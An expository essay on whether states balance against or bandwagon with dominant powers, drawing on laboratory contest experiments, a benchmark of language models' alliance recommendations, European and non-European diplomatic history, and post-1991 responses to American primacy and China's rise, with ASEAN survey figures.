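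The game also left out anarchy, because the experimenter enforced the players' deals. A weak player who joined the strong one for 30 points knew he would get them. A small state that joins a great power has no such assurance, and in the worked example a loss of trust raised the leader's limit from 73 to 104. These experiments can show how people choose partners when promises are safe, but not how much of the resistance to real leaders comes from fear of broken promises.

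### Fighting beside a future rival

Later contest experiments come closer to Powell's problem, because they let partners fight over what they win. In *Brothers in Arms* (2013), Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath put two players in an alliance against a single opponent. Players spent money to raise their side's chance of winning. In some versions winning allies split the prize equally, and in others they had to compete for it. Economic theory predicts that each ally will hold back and rely on the other's spending, and that the prospect of a second fight will make them hold back even more.

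The allies held back much less against the outsider than the theory predicted, even though they could not talk to each other and did not play together repeatedly. Once they had beaten the outsider, their restraint towards each other largely disappeared, but expecting this conflict did not discourage them from spending heavily on the common fight. This supports Polborn and Polborn's conclusion that partners can cooperate while expecting to become enemies. Because the experimenters assigned the alliances, the result does not show that the partners would have chosen each other.

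*Endogenous Group Formation in Experimental Contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) let players choose whether to form an alliance or fight alone. Players who chose an alliance contributed more than those the experimenters forced into one. The players most willing to spend heavily tended to prefer fighting alone. When the experimenters made them join an alliance, they spent even more, and their partners spent less. A determined state may avoid an alliance for the same reason, if it expects its allies to leave the work to it.

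People in such experiments also fight harder than their earnings justify. Roman Sheremeta reviewed thirty contest experiments in 2013 and found that in the median one people spent about 72 per cent more than the theory predicts. Some seem to value winning for its own sake. If leaders do too, coalitions may keep resisting after it no longer benefits them, and models based on calculated gain will underestimate opposition. But a government that fights too hard may lose many young men's lives, a far greater loss than part of a student's earnings from an evening's experiment. Governments also deliberate in groups, answer to others and can take months to decide. Laboratory results are more useful for finding out whether a mechanism can work than for estimating how often states will balance.

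### Asking language models what states should do

Researchers have also tested how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, choose between balancing and its alternatives. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 written scenarios, 100 of them about alliances, to find biases that could matter if governments used these systems for advice. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

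In one scenario, a rising state is challenging a dominant great power, and a neighbour of the rising state must choose whether to balance against it, out of fear that it will dominate the region, or bandwagon with it, in the hope of a more advantageous world order. Jensen and colleagues wrote the scenarios with "Actor A" and "Actor B" as placeholders, then replaced them with the names of real countries. The 100 alliance scenarios produced about 12,000 questions, and the researchers averaged the answers so that scenarios with many pairs of countries did not count for more than others.

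All seven systems recommended balancing most often for each of the five countries the researchers examined most closely: the United States, China, Britain, India and Russia. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they recommended it, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least likely to recommend it to China, Britain and Russia, and recommended passing the buck more often than the others did. For Russia, three of the seven systems recommended bandwagoning second most often.

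The study's design produced much of the preference for balancing, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. Every alliance scenario offered two options, one of which was always balancing. The other was bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, seeking dominance in 33 and buck-passing in 31. A system that chose at random would therefore have balanced half the time and bandwagoned 18 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would offer all four options at once, or use only the 36 scenarios that paired balancing with bandwagoning.

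Offering more options might also change the answers. In the scenarios about intervening abroad, which ranged from disaster relief to military force, the systems were less likely to choose a high level of involvement when they had a moderate option. The alliance scenarios had no middle option such as hedging, which many governments choose. The wording may have mattered too, since the options in the example used the words "balance" and "bandwagon". Those words will have appeared in a language model's training text on international relations mostly in work by scholars who think states usually balance, and the model's answer may reflect their view.

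The seven systems are also old, dating from 2024, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Jensen and colleagues tested the commercial ones in December of that year. Developers have since replaced them with far more capable systems, which may answer differently. The researchers kept most of the scenarios private to keep the answers out of training data, so that they could repeat the test on newer systems.

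Testing even a current system would show only what it recommends to an imaginary government. The system would have no territory to lose, and no ally could betray it after it answered. The scenarios were all in English and favoured rich and powerful countries, whereas the states most tempted to bandwagon are often small. The scenarios also had no correct answers to compare the recommendations with. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and foreign policy professionals, which would at least show whether the systems favour balancing more than people do.

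## What five centuries of diplomatic history show

European diplomats have left many treaties, dispatches and cabinet papers since about 1500. These records can show, at least in principle, how often governments have united against a leader, which laboratory games can't. Some scholars study particular crises and judge what each government was trying to do. Others count soldiers, warships and alliances over several centuries and look for patterns. Their results conflict, largely because they counted different things.

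### Schroeder's case against Waltz

The historian Paul Schroeder reviewed about three hundred years of European diplomacy in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994). He concluded that most states facing a dangerous power did not balance against it. They more often hid, by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet until the danger passed, or joined the stronger side. Some tried *transcending*, his term for ending the conflict through rules or institutions that bind everyone, including the state that caused it.

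One of his cases is the German crisis of 1785. Emperor Joseph II of Austria wanted to trade the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, for Bavaria. The smaller German states feared Austria, but many also feared Prussia, which was offering to protect them. Some of the smallest had no hope of stopping either power by force, so they appealed to the law of the Holy Roman Empire and tried to form a union of their own. Frederick the Great of Prussia then formed a league of princes under his leadership, and Joseph, who also lacked French support, gave up the exchange. The small states had planned to use the law to protect themselves from both great powers, although the result alone looks like a coalition that checked an expanding Austria.

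In the Baltic, smaller powers behaved like Schweller's jackals after Peter the Great destroyed the main Swedish army at Poltava in 1709. They joined Russia, in Schroeder's words, "mainly to get their share of the Swedish empire". Denmark and Saxony went back to war with Sweden that year, and Prussia and Hanover followed in 1715. When the fighting ended in 1721, Prussia had the port of Stettin, Hanover had Bremen and Verden, and Russia had replaced Sweden as the strongest power on the Baltic. George I, who ruled both Britain and Hanover, tried to organise resistance to Peter towards the end of the war, but by then he had helped to break the state best placed to contain Russia.

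Two realists, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, answered Schroeder in an exchange of letters, *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). They argued that he had confused Waltz's theory with neorealism as a whole. Their definition of neorealism requires only that states look after themselves and respond sensibly to outside dangers and opportunities. A small state that hides because it can't fight meets that requirement, as does one that helps to carve up Sweden. They also pointed to Robert Gilpin, a realist who expected one state to dominate for long periods because the others thought a challenge would fail.

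The Elmans defended Waltz by arguing that he never expected every state to balance. His theory allows for buck-passing among several great powers, and for governments that resist outside pressure for domestic reasons, so the slow reaction to Germany before the Second World War does not refute it. However, they conceded Schroeder's main finding. They wrote that if states in general rarely balance, this is inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions, and his supporters should reconsider the model. The Elmans would still keep it until somebody produced a better one.

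Schroeder replied, as Vasquez later would, that this defence made neorealism impossible to refute and therefore useless to historians. No state prefers loss to gain or extinction to survival, so a theory that counts every attempt to survive as confirmation cannot explain how a particular government will try to survive. He said he had attacked Waltz's version because it at least contained a definite claim about history that evidence could disprove.

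Schroeder has the better argument about prediction. Knowing in 1785 that the small German states would pursue their interests would have been little help in predicting what they would do. But the Elmans are right that his cases mostly show governments reacting to the strength and conduct of other states, rather than to domestic quarrels or their leaders' delusions. His evidence also includes many small states whose choices could not have decided the outcome. A leading state can fail even if most governments hide from it, as long as the few strong ones do not.

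### Systems in which one state conquered the rest

Almost all of this argument is about Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* that evidence from Europe can count against a universal law of balancing but can't establish one. They gathered eight studies of other times and places: the Assyrian empire and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, the later Greek states and Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the expansion of the Roman republic, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

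They counted an alliance or arms buildup as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. By this definition, a government that allies with the potential hegemon against a local enemy is bandwagoning, however frightening that enemy is. Walt would usually call the same decision balancing.

Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and they classify a system as hierarchical if one state has political and military dominance over most of it. Rome's system therefore counts as hierarchical, even though Rome never conquered the Parthians or most of the Germans. By this standard, they write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They then ask whether states had tried to balance but been overwhelmed.

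In ancient China, seven large states were competing by the fourth century BC, and Qin, the westernmost, reorganised its army, taxes and landholding more thoroughly than the others did. Its rivals could have copied it, and some began to, but reform takes power away from people who already have it. In the southern state of Chu, nobles killed the reforming minister Wu Qi in 381 BC, as soon as the king who had protected him died. Waltz relied on states imitating what works, but Wu Qi's death shows how a government can see what works and still fail to adopt it.

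Qin also broke up its opponents' alliances. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the volume's chapter on China, stresses that an ambitious state can exploit the free-rider problem by offering each opponent a separate reason to stand aside. According to the early Chinese histories, a Qin envoy in 313 BC promised the king of Chu a large tract of land if he broke with his ally Qi. The king did so, and Qin then claimed to have promised only a hundredth as much. Qin's rivals also weakened one another. In 284 BC several of them joined Qin against Qi, which then looked dangerous, and crippled one of the few powers that could later have resisted Qin. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered all six of its rivals. Qi stayed out while the other five fell, and then it surrendered.

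The Greek states made a similar but more forgivable mistake about Rome. In about 201 BC, Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, whose empire stretched from Anatolia to Iran, were taking territory from Egypt, whose king was a child. Pergamum and Rhodes lay in their path and asked Rome for help. The Romans defeated Philip in 197 BC and Antiochus a few years later. They abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC and destroyed Corinth in 146 BC. Arthur Eckstein calls his chapter on the crisis a study of "intra-Greek balancing". Pergamum and Rhodes did balance against the kings who threatened them, but this removed the obstacles to Rome, which was farther away but stronger.

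Kaufman and colleagues generalize this problem. When several states might come to dominate, a coalition that stops one of them may clear the way for another. People at the time also disagree about which state is the real danger. Under the strict definition, Pergamum was bandwagoning if Rome was already the potential hegemon in 201 BC, and balancing if Philip and Antiochus were. Unlike historians, the government of Pergamum did not know who would prevail.

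Rome was also hard to stop because it required the Italian communities it defeated to supply soldiers for its later wars, so each conquest made the next easier. A small lead can grow quickly when rulers know how to govern and tax what they take, but otherwise conquest ties down troops and drains money. The volume's editors think improvements in administration help explain why some empires outgrew every possible coalition.

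Fear and conquest don't explain every hierarchy, though. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute to Ming China and accepted a lower rank. The Vietnamese drove out an occupying Ming army in 1427, then resumed sending tribute. They would fight to govern themselves but not to be China's equal, which is hard to describe in a theory where states can only balance or bandwagon.

When one country threatened to dominate the centre of Europe, large powers from the continent's edges, such as Russia and later the United States, intervened against it. The Chinese states lacked this advantage. An expanding empire often makes such enemies by pushing into new regions and forcing the people there to organise. But newcomers aren't always available, and they may become the next hegemon, as happened in Greece.

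The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of cases. Empires leave records, so scholars know most about the ancient systems that produced a great empire. The eight well-documented systems may therefore overstate how often balancing fails. The editors compared their findings with a larger database covering most of known international history, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their cases refute the claim that states everywhere block a would-be hegemon, but don't show that European states failed to block one.

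### Armies and alliances since 1495

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the European claim statistically. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), they complained that scholars had rarely, if ever, systematically tested whether states balance against concentrations of power. Their finished study, published in 2005, covers the European great powers from 1495 to 1999. It tests whether other great powers were more likely to ally against the leading land power when it held a larger share of the great powers' combined military strength.

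They measured that strength by the size of armies. Suppose five great powers have armies of 350,000, 200,000, 180,000, 150,000 and 120,000. The total is a million, so the leader's share is 35 per cent. If the leader disbanded 100,000 men and the other armies stayed the same size, its share would fall to about 28 per cent. In their data, coalitions became markedly more likely once the leader's share reached roughly a third. Fiammenghi took his security threshold from this finding.

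Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their finding as systematic balancing against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but no systematic balancing against weaker leading land powers. This claim is narrower than Waltz's. It doesn't cover the ordinary years when one army is slightly larger than the rest, and it is consistent with most of the hiding and joining that Schroeder describes. It also fits Mearsheimer's view of when states pass the buck.

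Five hundred years of data provide few independent tests of this finding, because only a handful of states came close to dominating Europe by land in that time: the Habsburgs under Charles V and his successors, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, Germany twice, and arguably the Soviet Union. Observing each of them in many years does not add many more tests. Army size is also an imperfect measure of power. Russia kept the largest army in Europe for decades after 1815, but it was so slow to move and supply that Britain, France and Turkey could beat it in the Crimea.

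The causation may also run the other way, because a state that faces a hostile coalition has reason to expand its army. Germany did so in 1912 and 1913, when France and Russia had been allied for almost twenty years. In this case the army and the coalition had each encouraged the other, so the fact that both were large does not show that the army produced the alliance.

Even so, the study answers the objection to Waltz that European states were as ready to join a potential hegemon as to oppose it. Large concentrations of land power attracted more opposing coalitions than small ones, which should not have happened if states were equally ready to do either.

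### Why sea powers met less opposition

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found a different pattern when they applied the same question to the global maritime system, where the leaders have included the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States. They measured concentration by the leader's share of naval strength. As that share rose, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leader more often than against it, and the alliances with it were also larger.

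Their explanation is that a sea power seeks access to markets rather than the territory of other great powers, which it is also poorly equipped to take. A fleet can blockade ports, seize colonies and ruin merchants, but it can't occupy Berlin or Vienna, and countries that rely on their navies have usually kept small armies. A continental government could therefore tolerate British control of the sea, but not a French army on its border. In Walt's terms, the sea power had great aggregate power but less offensive capability and less threatening intentions.

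This explanation is limited to "other great powers". Britain took an enormous amount of territory from states that weren't on the list of great powers, and some of them did try to unite against it. In 1780 the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad, three of the strongest states in India, formed a coalition against the British East India Company. The Company bought off Hyderabad by returning a district it had occupied, then made a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782. In 1790 both joined the British in a war against Mysore, and they took a share of its land. Britain was the leading sea power, but to Indian rulers it was a land power with an army next door, and the Marathas and Hyderabad first balanced against it and then joined it for gain.

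European states also formed coalitions against Britain. France, Spain and the Dutch were all at war with it by the end of 1780, when much of its army was tied down in America. In 1800 Russia, Sweden, Denmark and Prussia formed a league of armed neutrals to stop the British from searching their merchant ships. According to the Center for International Maritime Security, the members agreed to protect convoys with combined squadrons, while a fleet of ten to fifteen ships of the line cruised in the North Sea. Prussia had little sea trade and joined reluctantly, under pressure from Russia and France. Sweden hoped to take Norway from Denmark, another member. The league collapsed in 1801, after the Russian tsar who had promoted it was murdered and a British fleet defeated the Danes at Copenhagen. These cases don't contradict a finding that such coalitions were less common, but they suggest that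 a sea power could provoke one by interfering with everybody's trade.

It is harder to explain why coalitions should become rarer as the leader's share grows. If other states do not fear sea powers, the size of the lead should make little difference. A larger lead may make resistance hopeless. A navy takes years to build, and the leader can sink or capture a small one before it is ready. The British seized nearly the whole Danish fleet in 1807. The weaker powers would then be past Fiammenghi's absolute threshold, at least on the water, and would be failing to form coalitions because they had given up, not because they trusted the leader.

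Continental powers also had less money for fleets because they had to defend themselves against each other. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that they could free resources for the sea only by forming strong alliances among themselves. An offshore power therefore tries to prevent such alliances by promising support to some continental states and threatening others, a strategy he calls "divide and deter". If he is right, British diplomacy partly explains the absence of coalitions, and a less skilful sea power might have faced more of them.

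The land and sea results are also less independent than they look. Austria, Russia and Prussia fought Napoleon with British money and help, so the same coalition counts both as balancing against the leading land power and as an alliance with the leading sea power. States may have sided with Britain largely because its enemies on land were so dangerous. Separating the two effects would require long periods in which no land power threatened Europe. The decades after 1815 come closest, and the continental powers did not unite against the Royal Navy then, despite Britain's enormous naval lead. Schroeder noticed something similar about the years after 1860, when the Germans worried more about Russia than about Britain.

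Alliance counts also miss internal balancing, in which a state resists a rival by building up its own strength. Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898 with Britain in mind, without finding an ally against Britain at sea. So the finding that great powers seldom allied against the leading sea power does not show that they were content with its lead.

These explanations imply different reactions if a leading sea power changes. If rivals tolerate it because it wants only trade, they would stop tolerating it once it annexed territory. If they tolerate it because it can't invade them, they would be alarmed if it built a large army and the ships to carry it. If they have merely given up, neither change would matter much until its lead began to shrink.

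### Neighbours, interests and weak governments

The statistics on land concern the great powers as a group, but some individual great powers still joined the potential hegemon. Frendem explains this by dropping the assumption that a state faces only one important threat. A potential hegemon may subjugate everyone, but a neighbour that is nowhere near dominating Europe may still take a province or the whole country. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. A great power that sends its army to help stop a distant hegemon leaves its borders exposed, and its neighbours may ally with the hegemon to take advantage.

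He therefore expects a government to compare the risk that balancing will expose it to its neighbours with the risk that joining the leader will lead to a bid for hegemony. It should balance if only the second risk is high, join the leader if only the first is high, and mix the two if both are high. Frendem tests the argument on European cases from 1683 to 1913, including a series of Austrian decisions, and reports that it predicts them very accurately. Austria is a good choice because it had several strong neighbours for most of that time, but it is also the kind of country for which the argument was most likely to work.

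In *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (2004), Kevin Sweeney and Paul Fritz argued instead that great powers choose allies whose interests resemble their own, so comparing strength alone predicts their alliances poorly. Two great powers that want the same things may ally whether or not they are already the stronger side, so joining the stronger side need not be rare or foolish. Schweller similarly held that governments choose allies with compatible goals, but he chose striking cases, while Sweeney and Fritz tested the idea on many alliances.

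Interests are hard to observe separately from alliances. Governments that fear the same enemy tend to vote together, trade together and sign similar treaties, and an analyst may record their shared fear as a shared interest. An analyst who judged France and Russia by their conduct after 1894 would have found many common interests, though the two had come together mainly because they were worried about Germany.

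In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, Carter (2022) tested together several explanations for why small countries bandwagon, most of which earlier scholars had proposed but not tested. She found that weak states do ally with aggressors in their own region when they face an external threat, especially if they also suffer from domestic strife. Her results support Walt's argument about weak states, and Larson's and David's arguments about insecure rulers.

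A weak government that allies with a dangerous neighbour may be yielding to it, or may want its protection against a third country, which Walt would count as balancing. Both cases would look the same in the data.

Carter recommends that status-quo states find unstable weak countries early and help them build a working bureaucracy, so that these countries need the aggressor less. That would help if bad administration causes the strife, but less if the government is unstable because much of the population wants it gone. In that case, a stronger bureaucracy might let the government repress its opponents and keep its alliance with the aggressor.

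### Why the counts disagree

Suppose ten governments face a rising power. Three sign an alliance against it and two arm without allies. Two stay neutral, two give in out of fear, and one joins the rising power to gain another state's land. A scholar who counts only alliances would say that 30 per cent balanced. One who also counts arming would say 50 per cent. A scholar who looks only at threatened states that took a side would leave out the two neutrals and the state that joined for land, and would report that five out of seven, or 71 per cent, balanced.

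The choice of states has a similar effect. Schroeder's small German principalities had no realistic chance of stopping Austria. Levy and Thompson looked only at great powers, which had more reason to try because they could affect the result. Carter began with weak states. These findings are compatible if strong states tend to resist a potential hegemon while many weak ones hide or join it, as Mearsheimer's and Walt's arguments would also suggest.

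Scholars must also decide whether to judge a system by how long its balance lasted or by how it ended. Frendem calls multipolarity the most common structure in history and gives the Chinese Warring States as an example. Kaufman and colleagues use the same states as an example of balancing that failed. Several Chinese powers coexisted for more than two centuries, so the system was balanced for most of its history, but Qin eventually conquered all the others.

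Formal alliances are easy to count because treaties have dates and signatures, but they are a poor guide to what governments will do. In July 1914 Britain had no treaty obliging it to fight beside France and Russia, but it went to war beside them in August. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed out in 1914 and attacked Austria-Hungary the following year. The United States fought Germany in 1917 and 1918 as an "associated power" without joining the alliance. A list of alliances for the summer of 1914 would have placed Italy in the wrong camp and left out two of the countries that did most to defeat Germany.

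A count of alliances also misses cooperation that succeeds without a treaty. In the spring of 1875, German newspapers and officials hinted at a new war against France, which was rebuilding its army faster than Bismarck liked. Britain and Russia both told Berlin they would object, and the crisis passed. No alliance formed, so the count would show no opposition to Germany, the leading land power. Yet Germany had learned that it might face a coalition, and that may have been enough to deter it. Bismarck may also never have intended to attack and wanted only to frighten the French, in which case the warnings changed little.

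The same uncertainty affects the whole record, because a low count of balancing coalitions could mean either that states seldom balance or that they seldom need to. If leaders hold back because they expect others to unite against them, coalitions will be rare where deterrence works best. The data will then show only the coalitions that formed against leaders who were not deterred, such as Napoleon and Hitler. Nexon, in the review essay *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks realists may be able to save only a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory. He would rather have scholars study balancing as a practice in its own right than as something that belongs to one school of thought.

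Historians can sometimes use documents to distinguish the two possibilities. If a leader dropped a plan to attack because its advisers warned that attacking would unite the neighbours, the threat of balancing worked, even though no treaty records it. Historians can find such evidence for a few well-documented governments, but rarely for the hundreds of quiet years that a statistical study has to include. Without it, a leader that feared a coalition looks the same as one that had no wish to expand.

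## American primacy and the rise of China since 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength, and political scientists began publishing forecasts of how other states would react. The years since then are an unusually fair test because these scholars made their predictions before they knew the outcome, unlike historians who study Napoleon.

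### Waltz's forecast

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called unipolarity, a system with only one great power, the least durable arrangement in international politics. He thought a dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. He also thought weaker states worry about what it will do later, even if it behaves with restraint, so he expected some of them to eventually restore a balance of power.

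Waltz argued that this had not happened yet because the Cold War left only one great power, so others would have to grow first. Earlier great wars had left several, which could quickly form a new balance. His candidates were China, Japan, the European Union (or a coalition led by Germany) and, in the more distant future, Russia. He thought Japan would eventually acquire nuclear weapons, and that NATO's expansion was pushing Russia towards China.

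Waltz thought theory could predict that a balance would return, but not when. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) object that such forecasts are usually impossible to refute, and cite Christopher Layne, who allowed up to fifty years for the balance to return. They are right about the timing, but Waltz's list of candidates can be checked.

He was right about China. In 2000 he counted five to seven Chinese missiles that could hit almost any American target. By 2025 outside experts estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads. Its navy also had more ships than the US Navy by then, though they were smaller on average. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent about $314 billion on its military in 2024, compared with $997 billion for the United States.

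He was wrong, or at least early, about the others. Japan still has no nuclear weapons. The European Union's members still make their own foreign and defence policies, and most belong to NATO, which grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024. No group of great powers has formed an alliance against the United States.

China's military build-up does not clearly count as balancing. Most estimates put its military spending below 2 per cent of national income, and a country whose economy has grown as much as China's could buy a large fleet without any particular enemy in mind. Its choice of weapons is better evidence of balancing. After the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, China invested heavily in missiles that can hit carriers and distant air bases. It would have little need for such missiles against a neighbour such as Vietnam.

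### Why no coalition formed in the 1990s

Walt's explanation was that most states did not feel threatened. The United States was far away, and its main allies had long experience of its leadership and did not expect it to take their land. Waltz's own essay quotes a European diplomat whose remark is good evidence for this view: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." France, for example, had much less to fear from a powerful United States across the Atlantic than from a powerful Germany on its border.

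William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for any coalition to match, and that any country that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours, who would then turn to Washington. His argument is close to Fiammenghi's idea of a threshold beyond which rivals give up. It implies that other states should start to balance once the lead shrinks, even if the United States still behaves well.

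Levy and Thompson's finding that leading sea powers meet less opposition offers a third explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth quote Levy's remark that few balance-of-power theorists in the older Western tradition would have predicted balancing against the United States. But the United States has also been a land power overseas. It kept about 100,000 troops in Europe and as many in East Asia around 2000, and later occupied Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of the countries that hosted its troops in peacetime wanted them there, so a full explanation also requires some of Walt's reasoning about intentions.

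The 1990s cannot show which explanation is right, because the United States was strong, distant and on good terms with most other great powers all at once. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is more informative because it made the United States look more aggressive while its lead stayed about the same. Walt would therefore expect more resistance, and Wohlforth would not.

### Soft balancing

France, Germany and Russia opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq at the United Nations but did not arm or ally against the United States. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, argued that second-tier powers had mostly abandoned "hard" balancing, meaning arms build-ups and opposing alliances, but had not become passive. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, wrote that they used international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and undermine American plans.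 He warned that hard balancing could follow if Washington kept pursuing aggressive unilateral military policies.

Brooks and Wohlforth object that governments obstruct the United States for more ordinary reasons. They may want export earnings, have a local security problem, think an American policy is foolish, or see votes in opposing it. Brooks and Wohlforth count an action as soft balancing only if the government would not have taken it against a weaker United States, the action could be expected to constrain American power, and the government is willing to give up something else it values. Without the link to power, they write, soft balancing is "a portentous-sounding term to describe conventional policy disputes and diplomatic bargaining".

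Brooks and Wohlforth point out that American allies were just as difficult during the Cold War. France left NATO's military command and bought up American gold, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam, but nobody mistook them for rivals. Brooks and Wohlforth then examined the four cases that supporters of soft balancing cited most: opposition to the Iraq war, European defence cooperation, Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia's partnerships with China and India. They found no empirical support for soft balancing in any of them.

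Russia's partnership with China was the hardest case for them, because Russian arms sales did shift military power away from the United States. They argue that Russia sold the weapons to save its defence industry. By 2000 only a fifth of Russia's operational weapons were modern, and its armed forces could not use most of what its factories made. Russia also sold India more advanced weapons than it sold China. Russia and China's 2001 friendship treaty had no mutual defence clause. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which the two countries had founded with Central Asian states, worked mainly on border disputes and Islamist militants. On 14 September 2001 it became the first international organisation to condemn the attacks on New York and Washington.

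Brooks and Wohlforth's view of the partnership between China and Russia was reasonable in 2005, but it no longer fits. They called trade between the two countries anaemic, but by 2023 it had reached about $240 billion a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, China bought Russian oil and sold Russia machine tools and electronics, even though the United States imposed sanctions on some of the Chinese firms involved. China therefore accepted some costs, which is one of Brooks and Wohlforth's tests for balancing. It still had no treaty obliging it to fight for Russia.

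Pape's warning came true for Russia and China but not for France and Germany, which repaired their relations with Washington within a few years. Russia and China had disputes with the United States near their own borders, over Ukraine and Taiwan. Walt's theory explains this difference better than the size of the American lead, which was the same for all four. Schweller could add that Russia and China both wanted territory that the existing order denied them.

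### China's neighbours

The political scientist David Kang argued in *China Rising* (2007) that China's neighbours had mostly accommodated its rise, although under balancing theory they should have been among the first to balance against it. East Asian countries traded heavily with China, settled many of their border disputes and saw no need for an arms race. Kang later pointed out that the region's military spending had fallen by nearly half as a share of national income since the end of the Cold War.

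Measuring military spending as a share of GDP makes a build-up hard to see in fast-growing countries. If a country's economy doubles and its military budget rises by half, a share of 3 per cent falls to 2.25 per cent, even though the country can buy many more ships. However, Kang is right that a frightened government would usually raise the share too.

Several governments have done more since he wrote. In December 2022 Japan decided to raise its defence spending to 2 per cent of national income, after decades at about 1 per cent, and to buy missiles that can reach the Chinese mainland. Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, a year after China had restricted imports of its wine, barley and coal. India drew closer to the United States, Japan and Australia after Chinese troops killed 20 of its soldiers in a border clash in 2020. In the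 Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte announced a "separation" from the United States in 2016, but his successor gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023, as Chinese ships harassed Filipino vessels in the South China Sea.

In all four cases, China pressured the country before its government acted, and the government cited that pressure. Walt's theory requires this order of events. The cases also fit Wohlforth's expectation that a challenger would meet opposition from its neighbours first. In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt (2025) concludes that a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail, and recommends that the United States help its Asian partners to balance against China.

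Kang's argument remains stronger for Southeast Asia, where most governments have avoided taking sides.

### How scholars measure hedging

Vietnam hedges between the United States and China. In September 2023 it raised its relationship with the United States to the highest level in its diplomatic ranking, which China and Russia already held. Three months later it welcomed Xi Jinping, China's leader, and signed dozens of agreements with China. Its ties with each power give it some protection against the other, but it forgoes the firmer help that an ally could expect.

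Hedging is difficult to measure because a country can have closer military ties with one power and closer economic ties with the other. Suppose a country holds 80 per cent of its military exercises with the United States and 20 per cent with China, while 75 per cent of its trade with the two powers is with China. If a researcher gives exercises and trade equal weight, the American share is 52.5 per cent, and the country looks almost evenly balanced. If exercises count three times as much as trade, the American share is about 66 per cent, and the country looks like an American partner. A researcher can't tell from either figure whether the government planned this mixture or let its generals and exporters act independently.

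Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, tries to make such judgements more consistent by using seven indicators to place a relationship at an early, moderate or advanced stage. He gives most weight to military cooperation that already works, because forces that have never trained together may fight badly even if their governments have signed a treaty. He notes that experts have called India and the United States "natural allies", while others have said that India is no closer to the United States than Russia or China is. When experts disagree this widely, a scholar can find balancing or hedging in India's policy by choosing which ties to count.

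### Asking Southeast Asians to choose

*The State of Southeast Asia*, an annual survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, includes a question that rules out hedging. Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) asked 2,008 people from the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) which power the group should choose if it "were forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals". Of these, 52.0 per cent chose China and 48.0 per cent the United States. China first took the lead in 2024, with 50.5 per cent, and lost it in 2025 (Malay Mail, 2026).

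| Country | Chose China, 2025 (%) | Chose China, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Malaysia | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 |
| Timor-Leste | 40.9 | 58.2 |
| Thailand | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Brunei | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| Laos | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 |
| Cambodia | 43.0 | 39.0 |
| Myanmar | 42.3 | 38.6 |
| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 |
| Average | 47.7 | 52.0 |

The institute seeks respondents who can inform or influence policy, rather than sampling the public. In 2026 about 43 per cent came from the private sector, 21 per cent from government, and most of the rest from universities, think tanks, charities and the media. They answered online between 5 January and 20 February. Because the sample isn't random, a change of a few points may only mean that different people took part.

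The average gives every country equal weight, so the 67 or so respondents from Timor-Leste count as much as Singapore's 246. Timor-Leste entered the average only in 2026, and without it China would have had 51.4 per cent. Weighting by population would give China about 57 per cent, mainly because of Indonesia. The four-point swing since 2025 matters less than the large shifts in Singapore, Vietnam and the Philippines, which all have close security ties or growing partnerships with the United States.

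The respondents chose China although Lin and colleagues found that more of them trusted the United States (44.0 per cent) than China (39.8 per cent). More than half (55.6 per cent) expected their country's relations with China to improve over the next three years, but only 32.8 per cent expected relations with the United States to improve under President Trump. Just over half named American leadership under Trump as a top geopolitical concern. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), this replaced China's behaviour as the region's biggest worry, and the war with Iran added to the shift towards China.

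Respondents who choose a power they distrust may be yielding to it or expecting to earn more from it, and the question does not separate these motives. The question is also about what ASEAN should do, so a respondent could want ASEAN to side with China while their own country keeps its American bases.

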